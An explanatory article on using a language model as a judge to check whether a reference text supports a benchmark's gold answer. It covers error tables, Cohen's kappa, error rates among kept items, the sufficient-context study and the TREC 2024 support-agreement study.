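# Using a language model to check that a reference text supports a benchmark's gold answer

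## What a support check does and how its errors are counted

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers. Researchers use it to measure language models by counting how often a model's answers match the recorded ones. Large benchmarks contain some wrong recorded answers, which make this count less accurate. Reading every item by hand is slow, so many benchmark builders give most of the reading to another language model. They show it a question, the recorded answer and a passage offered as evidence, ask whether the passage supports the answer, and drop the items that fail.

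An item in a benchmark with reference texts has three parts. The question is what the tested model will see. The gold answer is the answer the dataset records as correct. The reference text is the passage, page or set of documents that the builders offer as support for the gold answer. A support check asks a language model, called the judge, whether the reference text supports the gold answer. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes judging in general as a function that takes an item, some criteria and optional reference material, and returns a result, sometimes with an explanation. A support check requires the reference material, and its result is usually a yes or a no.

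The appeal of using a language model is that it can check far more answers than people can. For *BharatSynthQA* (2026), a dataset about Indian temples and religious heritage, a language model scored all 131,494 question–answer pairs, while people checked 200.

### One item from start to finish

Some benchmark builders give a language model a passage and ask it for a question and answer, while others collect questions from people and then look for a supporting page. Suppose a builder using the first method gives the model an invented passage that reads, "Masons finished the lighthouse at Marrick Point in 1871. Its keeper first lit the lamp in March 1872." The model writes the question "In what year did the keeper first light the lamp at Marrick Point?" but records the gold answer as 1871, the year the masons finished the lighthouse, instead of 1872.

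The first test is a string match, which takes the least computation. A program searches the reference text for the characters of the answer. It would catch a made-up year such as 1869, but the item passes because "1871" appears in the passage and the program cannot check which event the year belongs to.

Next the builder sends the judge a prompt, which contains instructions followed by the three parts of the item. The instructions might read, "Using only the text, decide whether it supports the answer to the question. Reply SUPPORTED or NOT SUPPORTED, and copy out the sentence you relied on." Small changes in the instructions can change which answers pass. For *MemoryDocDataSet* (2026), a benchmark built on conversations and long documents, two copies of one model judged the same items under different instructions. The strict copy had to fail any gold answer that the evidence did not unambiguously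 support, while the lenient copy had to pass an answer that was consistent with the evidence under any reasonable reading. For example, if the lighthouse passage stopped after its first sentence, it would not include the date of the first lighting. A first lighting in 1871 would then be consistent with the text but not supported by it.

With the full passage, a competent judge returns NOT SUPPORTED and the builder deletes the item. Some builders ask for grades instead of a yes or no and then set a cut-off. *BharatSynthQA* keeps only pairs that scored 5 out of 5 for correctness, which left 98,677 of them. Others do not let the judge delete anything. In *IndicIPR-QA* (2026), a benchmark on Indian intellectual property law, fixed rules do the filtering and the judges' scores serve only as diagnostics, partly because three small judges gave the same scores on all four criteria for just 8.0% of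 pairs. (Four matching scores out of four is a demanding standard, so 8.0% makes the judges look more at odds than they may be.)

Suppose the judge wrongly passes the lighthouse item. The last safeguard is an audit, in which people review a sample of the items the automatic check has already judged. If the builder kept 1,000 items and samples 50 of them, there is a one in twenty chance that a person will review the lighthouse item.

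### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A support check tests only whether a text supports an answer, not whether the answer is true, whether it is the only correct answer, or whether a test-taker's answer matches it. An item can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

The difference between support and truth is clearest when facts change. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, give an example from SelfAware, a benchmark released in 2023. Its gold answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?" is China, but the correct answer is now India. An encyclopedia page from 2015 would support the gold answer, so a judge given that page would be correct to pass the item, even though the answer is now false and a model that replies "India" is marked wrong. Jiang and colleagues examined time-sensitive questions in five well-known benchmarks and found that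 between 24% and 64% of the gold answers no longer matched current facts in July 2025. Their method for looking up current facts was right only about 90% of the time, so the true shares may differ somewhat.

An outdated reference text can also lead a model to give the outdated answer. On BoolQ, a benchmark that supplies a passage with each question, Jiang and colleagues subtracted the share of a model's answers that matched the gold answer from the share that matched current facts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the difference was 2.67 percentage points without the passage and −12.22 with it.

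A support check can deliberately set truth aside. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) had human raters ask whether a statement holds "according to" a source, and left the quality of the source to other tests. An answer can also be true but unsupported, as it would be if the gold answer for the lighthouse were 1872 and the passage mentioned only the masons. A judge might still pass that answer using parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training and can recall without being shown a text.

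Uniqueness fails when a question has several good answers. "Which lighthouse did masons finish in 1871?" has a true and well-supported answer, Marrick Point, but masons surely finished other lighthouses that year, and a test-taker who names one of them is right but gets no credit. Some filters have the judge check such properties one at a time. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), the judge decides separately whether every fact in an item concerns something with a single meaning ("bat" fails because it can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment) and whether every fact is true. The judge sees no reference text there, so neither verdict is a support check. Human reviewers can assess support and scope together. The annotators of *MisleadQA* (2026) had to decide whether a text clearly supports the gold answer for the question's intended scope. Both annotators answered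 yes to that and to two further questions for 149 of 150 released items.

Most readers will know judges from grading, where the judge receives the question, the gold answer and a test-taker's answer, but no reference text, and decides whether the two answers match. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines an ideal grader as one that follows the gold answer it is given. Many published figures on the reliability of judges come from grading, and they apply only in part to support checks, because comparing two short answers is a different task from finding the basis for one of them in a long document. The consequences of errors also differ, since a grading error changes one test-taker's mark on one question, whereas an unsound item that passes a support check stays in the benchmark for everybody.

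### Two filters from 2026

*GRACE*, by Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), is a set of 1,915 legal questions with reasoning and answers, all based on Canadian federal legislation. One language model wrote the questions and a second answered them, and both had to quote the parts of the statute they relied on. A program then searched the statute for each quotation.

A plain search for each quotation would have thrown out good items, because the answering model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied and skipped the text between, which is a legitimate way to quote a law. Xu and colleagues therefore accepted four tiers of match: an exact copy, a copy that differed only in spacing or emphasis, a copy that also differed in details such as quotation marks and section notes, and a quotation assembled from fragments that each occur word for word in the act. They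 removed any question with a quotation that fit none of these tiers.

An answer can quote the act accurately and still argue badly, so Xu and colleagues next had a judge model score each answer against the full act. They had already used writing and answering models from different families (a family is a line of models from one developer) to reduce the tendency of models to favour their own output, and they took the judge from a third. The judge had to work through the act before reading the answer's conclusion, and had to name a specific defect whenever it gave less than full marks. One of its four scores, for whether the legal propositions trace back to the act, is close to a support check. The others cover the soundness of the reasoning, its completeness and its fit to the task.

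But the judge read only a sample, and the items it didn't read stayed in the dataset. A Canadian legal expert agreed to review some examples but did not finish before the submission deadline. For items outside the judge's sample, the evidence of quality is the string match, the same kind of test that let the lighthouse item through.

*SciToT* (Fris, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 11,499 machine-written queries like those a researcher might post when half remembering a paper, with details such as the topic, a method and perhaps a plot with purple and green regions. The task is to find the paper, so each query has a target document instead of a gold answer. Checking whether that document matches the remembered details closely resembles a support check. The judge received the query with the paper's full text and figures, assessed each detail in turn, and then graded the match from 0 to 2.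 Fris and colleagues discarded the items graded 0.

The check removed two of the 11,501 items, and a manual check confirmed both. Another 369 items scored 1 and stayed in. The low number of removals alone could mean either that the queries were very good or that the judge was lax.

### The two-by-two table and Cohen's kappa

To count the judge's errors, a builder needs a set of items that both people and the judge have checked. An item is sound if its reference text supports its gold answer, and the human verdict is treated as the truth. Each item then falls into one of four cells, depending on the human verdict and the judge's verdict. The counts below are for 1,000 invented items.

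| | Judge passes the item | Judge fails the item |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, according to people | 760 | 40 (false rejections) |
| Unsound, according to people | 40 (false acceptances) | 160 |

A false acceptance is an unsound item that the judge passes, and a false rejection is a sound item that it fails. Papers often call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but they disagree on which is which. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats "correct" as the positive class, so a wrongly accepted response is a false positive. In *RARE* (2026), the positive class is "Fail", so a false positive is a sound item that is rejected.

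The simplest summary of the table is raw agreement, the share of items on which people and the judge give the same verdict. Here it is 920 of 1,000, or 92%. Raw agreement is a poor measure of a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 95 of every 100 items are sound, a judge that passes every item agrees with people 95% of the time but catches none of the unsound items.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

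κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if people and the judge each assigned their own proportions of passes and fails at random. In the table, people find 80% of items sound and the judge passes 80%, so p_e = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret through disagreements. The observed disagreement here is 8%, a quarter of the 32% expected by chance, so kappa is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In their example, two obstetricians agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart recordings, and this 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.69.

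Kappa gives false rejections and false acceptances equal weight, although a false rejection loses the benchmark builder one good question and a false acceptance can penalise every test-taker who answers correctly. Let a, b, c and d be the four counts in the table, read left to right and top to bottom. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical analysis of kappa-like statistics, gives kappa as 2(ad − bc) / ((a + c)(c + d) + (b + d)(a + b)). Swapping b and c, the counts of the two kinds of error, does not change this value.

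Kappa also drops when almost all items belong to one class. On 100 *SciToT* queries, Fris and colleagues report an average weighted kappa of 0.362 between the judge and two human annotators, and only 0.210 between the annotators themselves. The weighting gives partial credit for near misses on the three-point scale. These values are low, but the judge and the annotators gave the top grade more than 90% of the time, so a few disagreements are enough to pull kappa down. A bigger problem is that neither annotator gave any of the 100 queries a 0, the grade for queries the filter is meant to remove, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often the judge would miss one.

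### The error rate among kept items

Someone who downloads a benchmark has a narrower question: of the items that survived the check, how many are unsound? Let g be the share of sound items before the check, s the share of sound items that the judge accepts, and f the share of unsound items that it accepts. As a share of all items, gs are sound and kept, and (1 − g)f are unsound and kept. Dividing the unsound kept items by all the kept items gives

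error rate among kept items = (1 − g)f / ((1 − g)f + gs)

Each row shows the results for a judge with s = 0.95 and f = 0.20 on one of three pools of 1,000 items. The middle row repeats the example from the table above.

| Sound before the check (g) | Items kept | Unsound items kept | Error rate among kept items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 935 | 4 | 0.4% | 94.7% | 0.36 |
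| 0.80 | 800 | 40 | 5.0% | 92.0% | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 575 | 100 | 17.4% | 87.5% | 0.75 |

The judge is the same in every row, but the data it accepts has a higher error rate when the original data had more errors. Kappa does not track this final error rate. It is 0.75 both for the pool that ends with 5% errors and for the one that ends with 17%, and it is lowest for the pool that ends with the fewest errors.

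The check multiplies the ratio of unsound to sound items by f/s, here about 0.21, whatever the ratio was to begin with. So a builder can get a cleaner benchmark by improving the judge or by writing better items. This calculation assumes that f is the same for every pool, which may not be true. The mistakes left in carefully written data are probably subtler, and a judge would then miss more of them.

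An f of 0.20 is not pessimistic. In *DKL* (2026), a study of how models learn from books, a judge filter removed about 71% of the question–answer pairs that people had identified as ill-formed, so it missed about 29%. That judge was given the question and the gold answer but no reference text, so it is similar to a support check but not the same. With an f of 0.29 instead of 0.20, the error rates for g = 0.8 and g = 0.5 rise to about 7% and 23%.

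Adding a second judge and keeping only the items that both accept can remove more errors, but real judges share many of their mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, the ratio would be multiplied by 0.21 twice, and the worst pool in the table would end with about 4% errors instead of 17%. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading models from different companies choose the better of two responses, and found an average correlation of 0.56 between their errors. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The exact figures may not transfer to support checks, which are a different task. But Hossain and colleagues also found that errors were about as correlated across companies as within one, so a judge from another model family, such as the one in *GRACE*, may not be fully independent.

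To use this arithmetic, a builder needs estimates of g, s and f. Lee and colleagues show how to get them when a model grades responses, and their method also works here because it needs only yes-or-no verdicts and human labels. People label a sample of items to estimate s and f. The sample must include items that the judge rejected, because s and f cannot be estimated from accepted items alone. If the judge passes a share p of the whole pool, then g = (p − f) / (s − f). In the bottom row of the table p is 0.575, so g is (0.575 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.5. In one of their examples, where the judge accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones, it takes about 200 labelled cases to estimate the true share to within an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

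Most audits sample only accepted items, so they measure the error rate among kept items but leave f unknown. Even when an audit finds no faults, the true error rate may be above zero. For *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), reviewers read 50 judge-approved groups of forecasting questions of each of three types and found no faulty ones, but the true rate for each type could still be as high as 5.82% at 95% confidence. Builders usually delete the faulty items an audit finds, so the measured rate describes the pool before the deletions. As *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) points out, measuring the rate for the released benchmark would require a fresh sample drawn after the deletions.

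## Deciding what counts as support: Google's sufficient-context study

Using the two-by-two table requires a definition of a supported answer, and which items pass depends on that definition. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed one that doesn't use the gold answer. Under their definition, a text is sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question, whatever the answer is.

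Joren and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and a language model answers from them. Users of such a system have no gold answer, so the judge in this study isn't given one. This makes its task similar, but not identical, to checking whether a text supports a gold answer. The study's hard examples and comparison of methods still apply to benchmarks, but its error rates may not carry over directly.

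### Sufficient context and entailment

Joren and colleagues define a text as sufficient context for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. "Plausible" here means an answer of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. The text must also allow a definitive answer. They class a text as insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question needs specialised knowledge that the text leaves out.

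An entailment check takes one particular answer and tests whether the text, if true, makes that answer true. The relevant version here is Rashkin and colleagues' framework, Attributable to Identified Sources, which tests whether a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is a statement read relative to a time t. A bare "1871" is not a statement, so a rater has to combine it with the question to get "The keeper first lit the lamp at Marrick Point in 1871." The time matters for statements such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which a biography supports for a reader in 2021 but not for one in 2010. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023), three raters judged each question, answer and passage. They first said whether they could interpret the answer and only then whether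 the passage supported it, and the majority vote set the label.

A text that entails the gold answer is sufficient, because it supports an answer. But a sufficient text may support a different answer from the gold one. In the lighthouse item, the passage dates the first lighting to March 1872, which is enough to answer the question, but the gold answer is 1871. A judge asked only about sufficiency would correctly say yes, and the item would stay in the benchmark with the wrong gold answer.

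Like a support check, a sufficiency test does not check whether the text is true, so a sufficient text can still support a wrong answer. Joren and colleagues accepted this deliberately because they wanted a measure that works without gold answers and is unaffected by errors in them. They later examined cases in which their judge had rated the text sufficient but a model's answer did not match the gold answer. In some of these cases, the gold answer conflicted with the source.

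### Bob, Mia, Ali and the minimum wage

Joren and colleagues test their definition on three invented people. The question about Bob is where he was born, and the text says only that his mother was born in New York. That is insufficient, and it does not entail "New York" either. But the judge may combine facts, so the text becomes sufficient if it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. (Longer questions, where every step needs its own evidence, come up again with BrowseComp-Plus.)

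In one example, the question is "What sport does Mia play?" and the text mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call this text sufficient because it has an answer whichever Mia the questioner means. That rule is reasonable for a chatbot, which can mention both, but poor for a benchmark, because the question has no unique answer. An entailment check may well pass the item too, since one Mia in the text does play basketball.

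Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context allows some outside knowledge. In one of their examples, the question asks which country Ali lives in, and the text says that he "lives in Paris". They count this as insufficient, because Paris could be the one in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, but the judge has to know that no train runs from Texas to Marseille. Rashkin and colleagues have a similar example, in which a text gives the running times of three films and the statement to check is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. A rater must know that these three films make up the trilogy.

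Entailment implies sufficiency only if people apply both tests equally strictly. Many readers of the short version of Ali's text would affirm "According to the text, Ali lives in France", and Rashkin and colleagues let the builder choose how confident the hearer must be. If the builder requires little confidence, a text can entail an answer and still be insufficient by the stricter standard.

A text can also be true and on topic but about the wrong date. *MisleadQA* deliberately includes such texts. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the misleading text gives the figure for 1 January 2016. When six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters were asked whether texts of this kind applied to the question, they recognised only 62.4% of them as out of scope, although each text stated the date, place or entity it was about.

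The table applies three tests to these examples. The gold answers are illustrative, and the one for the minimum wage is the 2016 figure, recorded by mistake.

| Text and question | Gold answer | Answer string in text? | Sufficient context? | Entails the gold answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp first lit in March 1872; masons finished in 1871 | 1871 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bob's mother was born in New York; where was Bob born? | New York | Yes | No | No |
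| Two Mias, two sports | Basketball | Yes | Yes | For one Mia |
| Ali lives in Paris; which country? | France | No | No | Depends on the bar |
| The same, plus the train to Marseille | France | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wage for 2016; the question asks about 2015 | The 2016 figure | Yes | No | No |

### Five methods on 115 items

To test whether a program could apply the definition, Joren and colleagues assembled 115 questions with texts from the datasets PopQA, FreshQA, Natural Questions and EntityQuestions. They deliberately made the set hard, for instance by adding closely related material that did not answer the question. People labelled each text as sufficient or insufficient without using the gold answers.

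Three of the methods saw only the question and the text. Two of these used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from May 2024, once with instructions alone and once with a worked example as well. The prompt told the model to list the smaller questions it would need to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, to answer each of them, and then to give a verdict. It also gave the date on which to imagine the question being asked. The third was FLAMe, a smaller model trained for judging, which read the text in chunks and accepted it if any one chunk was sufficient. (The FLAMe prompt printed in the appendix has its two labels swapped, so that "sufficient" means the documents are not sufficient. FLAMe scored well enough that this is probably a slip in the appendix.)

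The remaining two methods also received the gold answer. TRUE-NLI, a model trained to recognise entailment, checked whether the text entailed the answer. The other method simply searched the text for the answer string.

The published precision and recall figures fit a set of 62 sufficient and 53 insufficient items, which gives the error counts below. (Another table in the paper implies 63 and 52.)

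| Method | Sees the gold answer | Accuracy | False acceptances (of 53) | False rejections (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | No | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| FLAMe | No | 87.8% | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
| TRUE-NLI | Yes | 82.6% | 3 | 17 |
| Answer string occurs | Yes | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |

In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a Google blog post about the study, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) put the accuracy at "at least 93%", but 115 items are too few to show that. The 95% confidence interval for 107 correct verdicts runs from roughly 87% to 96%. The false-acceptance rate, which matters most to a benchmark builder, is even less certain, at 7.5% (4 out of 53) with an interval from about 3% to 18%. The models also all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

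TRUE-NLI would make a better filter than its fourth place in accuracy suggests. Its precision, the share of accepted items that were sufficient, was 0.938, and Gemini's best was 0.935. With either method, about 6% of the items kept would be insufficient. But TRUE-NLI's recall, the share of sufficient items it accepted, was only 0.726, compared with 0.935 for Gemini, so a builder using TRUE-NLI would throw away more than a quarter of the sufficient items.

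Joren and colleagues expected this pattern, since entailment is the stricter condition. I would not put all of it down to the definition, though.

TRUE-NLI scored the text in chunks and kept the highest score, so it could miss an answer that depended on facts in two different chunks. If a gold answer was wrong, TRUE-NLI was right to reject the item, but the comparison counted the rejection as an error whenever people had found the text sufficient. This made its result look somewhat worse than it should have, but Joren and colleagues also made it look better by choosing the cut-off score that worked best on these same 115 items.

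A program can easily make a larger test set by editing sufficient texts to make them insufficient, but the edits can reveal which texts are insufficient. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,214 pairs of texts from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one passage. In one text of each pair, they swapped the name that links two passages, which breaks the chain of reasoning. A score based only on how predictable each passage was to a language model picked out the intact text almost perfectly (0.997, where 0.5 is chance), without checking whether the passages fitted together. A judge that scores near-perfectly on edited texts may likewise be detecting the edits. The 115 items are less prone to this problem because people read and labelled each one.

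### Why string matching does well, and where it fails

Searching for the answer string requires no understanding of the text, but its results matched people's judgments on 80.9% of a deliberately difficult set, probably because the texts were already about the right subject. For example, if a page about a singer mentions the town that a dataset gives as her birthplace, the page usually says that she was born there.

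The 15 false rejections could occur because the text words the answer differently, such as "August 13, 1896" where the gold answer is "13 August 1896", or because the answer does not appear in the text in any form. Rashtchian and Juan mention a FreshQA question about how many food allergens US law requires on labels. The answer is nine, and the supporting page lists them in a table, so a reader has to count. The 7 false acceptances are texts that contain the answer without enough information to reach it, like the one about Bob's mother.

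Gu, Jedidi and Lin (*NanoKnow*, 2026) measured coincidental matches on a much larger scale. They wanted to know which questions nanochat, a small language model, could have learned to answer from its training text, a public collection of 97 million web documents. They took 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and 10,570 from SQuAD, whose answers are phrases from Wikipedia. For each question, they retrieved the 100 documents that best matched its words and searched them for the gold answer. They extracted each match with the 256 words on either side and asked the model Qwen3-8B whether the passage directly answered the question or the match was a coincidence.

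The string search found a match for 73.9% of the Natural Questions items, and 66.2% also passed the model's check. For SQuAD, the shares were 78.9% and 70.9%. Gu and colleagues say that about 11% of string matches were coincidental, although these percentages imply a figure closer to 10%. One question they class as unsupported is "Love Yourself by Justin Bieber is about who?" The gold answer is Rihanna, a name that many pages could contain without mentioning the song.

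This figure counts questions, and a question was dropped only if none of its passages passed. The share of individual passages that matched only by coincidence could therefore be much higher. That higher rate would apply to a benchmark with one reference text per question.

Gu and colleagues also checked the rejections indirectly. They asked a nanochat model the unsupported questions without any text, and it got 0.8% right for Natural Questions and 1.5% for SQuAD, compared with 19.6% and 11.4% for the supported ones. This suggests the check did not discard many questions whose answers the model had seen in training. The test does not measure how many accepted passages were unsound.

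### More than half of MuSiQue?

Joren and colleagues next ran their best judge on published datasets. One was MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions chain together two to four simpler ones. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, which should include everything needed to answer it, but the judge rated 55.4% of a random sample of 500 questions as lacking sufficient context. For FreshQA, where people had picked the web pages by hand, the figure was 22.6%. Many HotpotQA questions also lacked sufficient context, but Joren and colleagues had retrieved those passages themselves, so the result reflects their search as much as the dataset.

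The 55.4% is the judge's count, and none of the 115 human-labelled items came from MuSiQue. Earlier checks by the dataset's builders gave much better results. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) gave people 125 questions with the same 20 paragraphs. Their answers scored 78.0 out of 100 for word overlap with the gold answers, which would be hard to reach if most of the texts lacked enough information. One of the builders also read 50 items from a version in which half the questions are deliberately unanswerable, and agreed with the recorded label for 45. Even if all five disagreements were over answerable questions, about 80% of the answerable questions would have had enough text.

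The judge accepted 44.6% of the MuSiQue items. If 80% of them were sufficient and its false-acceptance rate was still 7.5%, the formula from the previous section implies that it rejected about 46% of the sufficient items, compared with 6% on the labelled set. Such a large change is possible because MuSiQue questions are longer and, under the definition, the judge must not infer connections that the text does not state. One MuSiQue question asks which currency people use where Billy Giles died. To answer it, a reader has to find that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland and that Northern Ireland uses the pound. A strict judge might fail a text that didn't say Belfast is in Northern Ireland, though most people would fill in that step without noticing.

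The tested models also answered correctly surprisingly often when the judge had rated the text insufficient. GPT-4o got 61.4% of those MuSiQue questions right, compared with 83.4% when the judge had rated the text sufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of the correct answers given with insufficient text to parametric knowledge, and they also list lucky guesses and mistakes by the judge. Their data do not separate these causes, so the true share of MuSiQue items with insufficient text could be well below 55.4%.

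Results from two other benchmarks give builders reason to review rejected items before deleting them. For *MOSAIC* (2026), which combines text, images and audio, people reviewed 70 items that a model had rejected and found the evidence sufficient in 52.9% of cases. For *MisleadQA*, two strong models from 2026 flagged 266 items for at least one possible fault, and a human reviewer removed only 64.

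### Showing or hiding the gold answer

If a benchmark builder hides the gold answer from the judge, the answer can't influence the verdict. This matters because later experiments show that hints can sway judges. But the judge then can't confirm that the text supports the gold answer, so the lighthouse item would pass.

By contrast, the prompt in *NanoKnow* shows the judge the matched answer under the words "ANSWER FOUND IN TEXT", which is close to telling it what to conclude. Gu and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the judge to be strict and to accept only passages that directly answer the question. They did not test the prompt without the matched answer, so the size of any bias is unknown.

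The 115-item comparison also can't show whether giving a model the gold answer helps, because only an older entailment model and a string search were given it, not Gemini. A fair test would have run Gemini on the same items with and without the gold answer, and had people label whether each text supported that particular answer.

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, did show the answer to a strong general model and asked for one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or insufficient. The extra verdict is useful to a benchmark builder, because "refuted" suggests that the gold answer is wrong, as in the lighthouse item, while "insufficient" suggests that the builder should look for a better text. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 0.728 on this task (an average over the three verdicts, where 1 is perfect), and a system trained for the task scored 0.908. But the texts were generated automatically,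 and the trained system had learned from examples made the same way. On a different dataset, where the task was to detect unsupported answers, GPT-4o did far better than the trained system (0.739 against 0.334).

Automatic entailment scores are also more reliable for averages than for single items. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) found that these scores correlated at 0.96 with human ratings across whole systems but were noisier for individual questions. When systems used the score to choose their passages, human raters rated them lower than the score predicted. A benchmark filter has the same weakness because it selects items by score, including those the score overrates.

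A builder can combine the two designs by having the judge answer the question from the text alone, then comparing its answer with the gold one in a second step. In the lighthouse example, the judge would answer 1872, which doesn't match the gold answer of 1871, and the builder would find the mistake. Trivedi and colleagues used a filter of this kind on the simple questions from which they built MuSiQue. They ran five question-answering models and removed a question if none of the models' answers shared a single word with the gold answer. This lenient rule was meant to catch only obvious errors.

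This method relies on a comparison that is itself a grading task with its own errors, and a model may answer from parametric knowledge even when the text doesn't help. It also rejects sound items that are too hard for the model, which are often the most useful ones in a benchmark. Google has moved towards showing the checking model an answer. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system in which the model that checks for sufficient context reads a draft answer along with the question and the retrieved text. The model then lists what is missing, and the system searches again.

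## Agreement with human assessors: the TREC 2024 support study

Joren and colleagues had only 115 labelled items, too few to estimate precisely how often a judge accepts a text it should reject. A much larger set of human verdicts comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Organisers set a task, research teams submit their systems' output, and trained assessors grade it. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares the assessors' verdicts on 10,907 items with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

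### One sentence, one passage, three grades

The systems in this track answered questions from Bing search logs, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, and cited web passages for the sentences in their answers. Each graded item paired one answer sentence with the first passage it cited. The grade was full support if the passage backed everything in the sentence, partial support if it backed some of it, and no support if it backed none. The pairs came from 45 submissions on 36 topics. GPT-4o graded every pair and returned a grade without an explanation. Its prompt suggested putting "according to the citation" in front of the sentence.

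This task is closer to a support check than the sufficient-context test is, because the judge sees a statement and decides whether the text supports it. But a sentence from one of these systems often makes several claims, while a gold answer usually makes one, so partial support should be rarer in a benchmark. Full support was also much less common in this pool than in a typical benchmark, since assessors working without help found it for only 41% of pairs.

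For 22 topics (6,742 pairs), the assessors graded from scratch. For the other 14 (4,165 pairs), they saw GPT-4o's grade next to each pair and could keep or change it. Their grades matched GPT-4o's on 56% of the pairs they graded from scratch and 72% of the pairs where they saw its grade. The full breakdown appears in the conference version of the study, *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025). In each cell below, the first figure is for grading from scratch and the second is for grading with GPT-4o's grade visible.

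| Assessor's grade | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7% / 15.9% | 15.1% / 8.5% | 5.9% / 6.3% |
| Partial support | 2.8% / 1.8% | 11.9% / 18.7% | 9.8% / 5.4% |
| Full support | 1.5% / 1.3% | 8.9% / 4.7% | 30.4% / 37.5% |

Thakur and colleagues do not report Cohen's kappa for the whole set, but these totals are enough to calculate it. When assessors labelled from scratch, chance would produce about 34% agreement, which gives a kappa of about 0.33. When they could see the model's label, kappa is about 0.57. Some disagreements are between neighbouring grades, and a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for those raises the from-scratch value to about 0.51.

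A builder using GPT-4o as a filter would keep the pairs it graded as fully supported. The assessors agreed with that grade for about 66% of these pairs when grading from scratch (30.4 out of 46.1) and about 76% when they could see GPT-4o's label. If the assessors grading from scratch were always right, 34% of the kept pairs would be errors, and GPT-4o would have accepted about 27% of the unsound pairs and 75% of the sound ones. Most of the unsound pairs it accepted had partial support. But a builder who also kept the pairs GPT-4o graded as partially supported would accept 61% of the pairs for which the assessors found no support.

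### Ranking systems well while misjudging single items

TREC's main purpose is to compare systems, and GPT-4o did well at that. Thakur and colleagues gave each pair 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. They averaged each system's points first over the sentences that had a citation and then over all sentences, which lowered the score of systems that left sentences uncited. They then compared the assessors' ranking of the systems with GPT-4o's using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the two averages, tau was 0.88 and 0.89 when the assessors judged from scratch, and 0.79 and 0.82 when they could see GPT-4o's label. A tau of 0.88 means that about 94 of every 100 pairs of systems are in the same order, if there are no ties.

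A judge that gives the wrong grade to many single pairs can still rank systems well. GPT-4o's scores were on average 0.11 higher than the assessors', but a bias that is the same for every system doesn't change their order. Random errors also tend to average out. For a single pair, the gap between the two scores typically differs from 0.11 by about 0.39, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. But each system's average is based on roughly 150 pairs, so if the errors were independent, the typical error in the average would be only about 0.03, small enough to distinguish a system that scored 0.79 from one that scored 0.58.

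In the same data, agreement is much lower when scores are averaged over fewer pairs. One system's answer to one topic has only about seven pairs, and at that level tau was 0.47 and 0.54 from scratch.

A filter keeps or drops each item on a single verdict, so errors in those verdicts can't average out. People who later use the benchmark average scores over many items, and a few unsound items may not change which model ranks first, even though each can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

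An even cruder judge can rank systems well. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024; a different Thakur from the TREC study's lead author) had people and various automatic judges grade nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions against reference answers, with no reference text. One automatic judge simply searched each reply for the reference answer. Its agreement with people on single answers was mediocre, at 0.64 on Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa. But its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, matching GPT-4 Turbo, which had a pi of 0.87.

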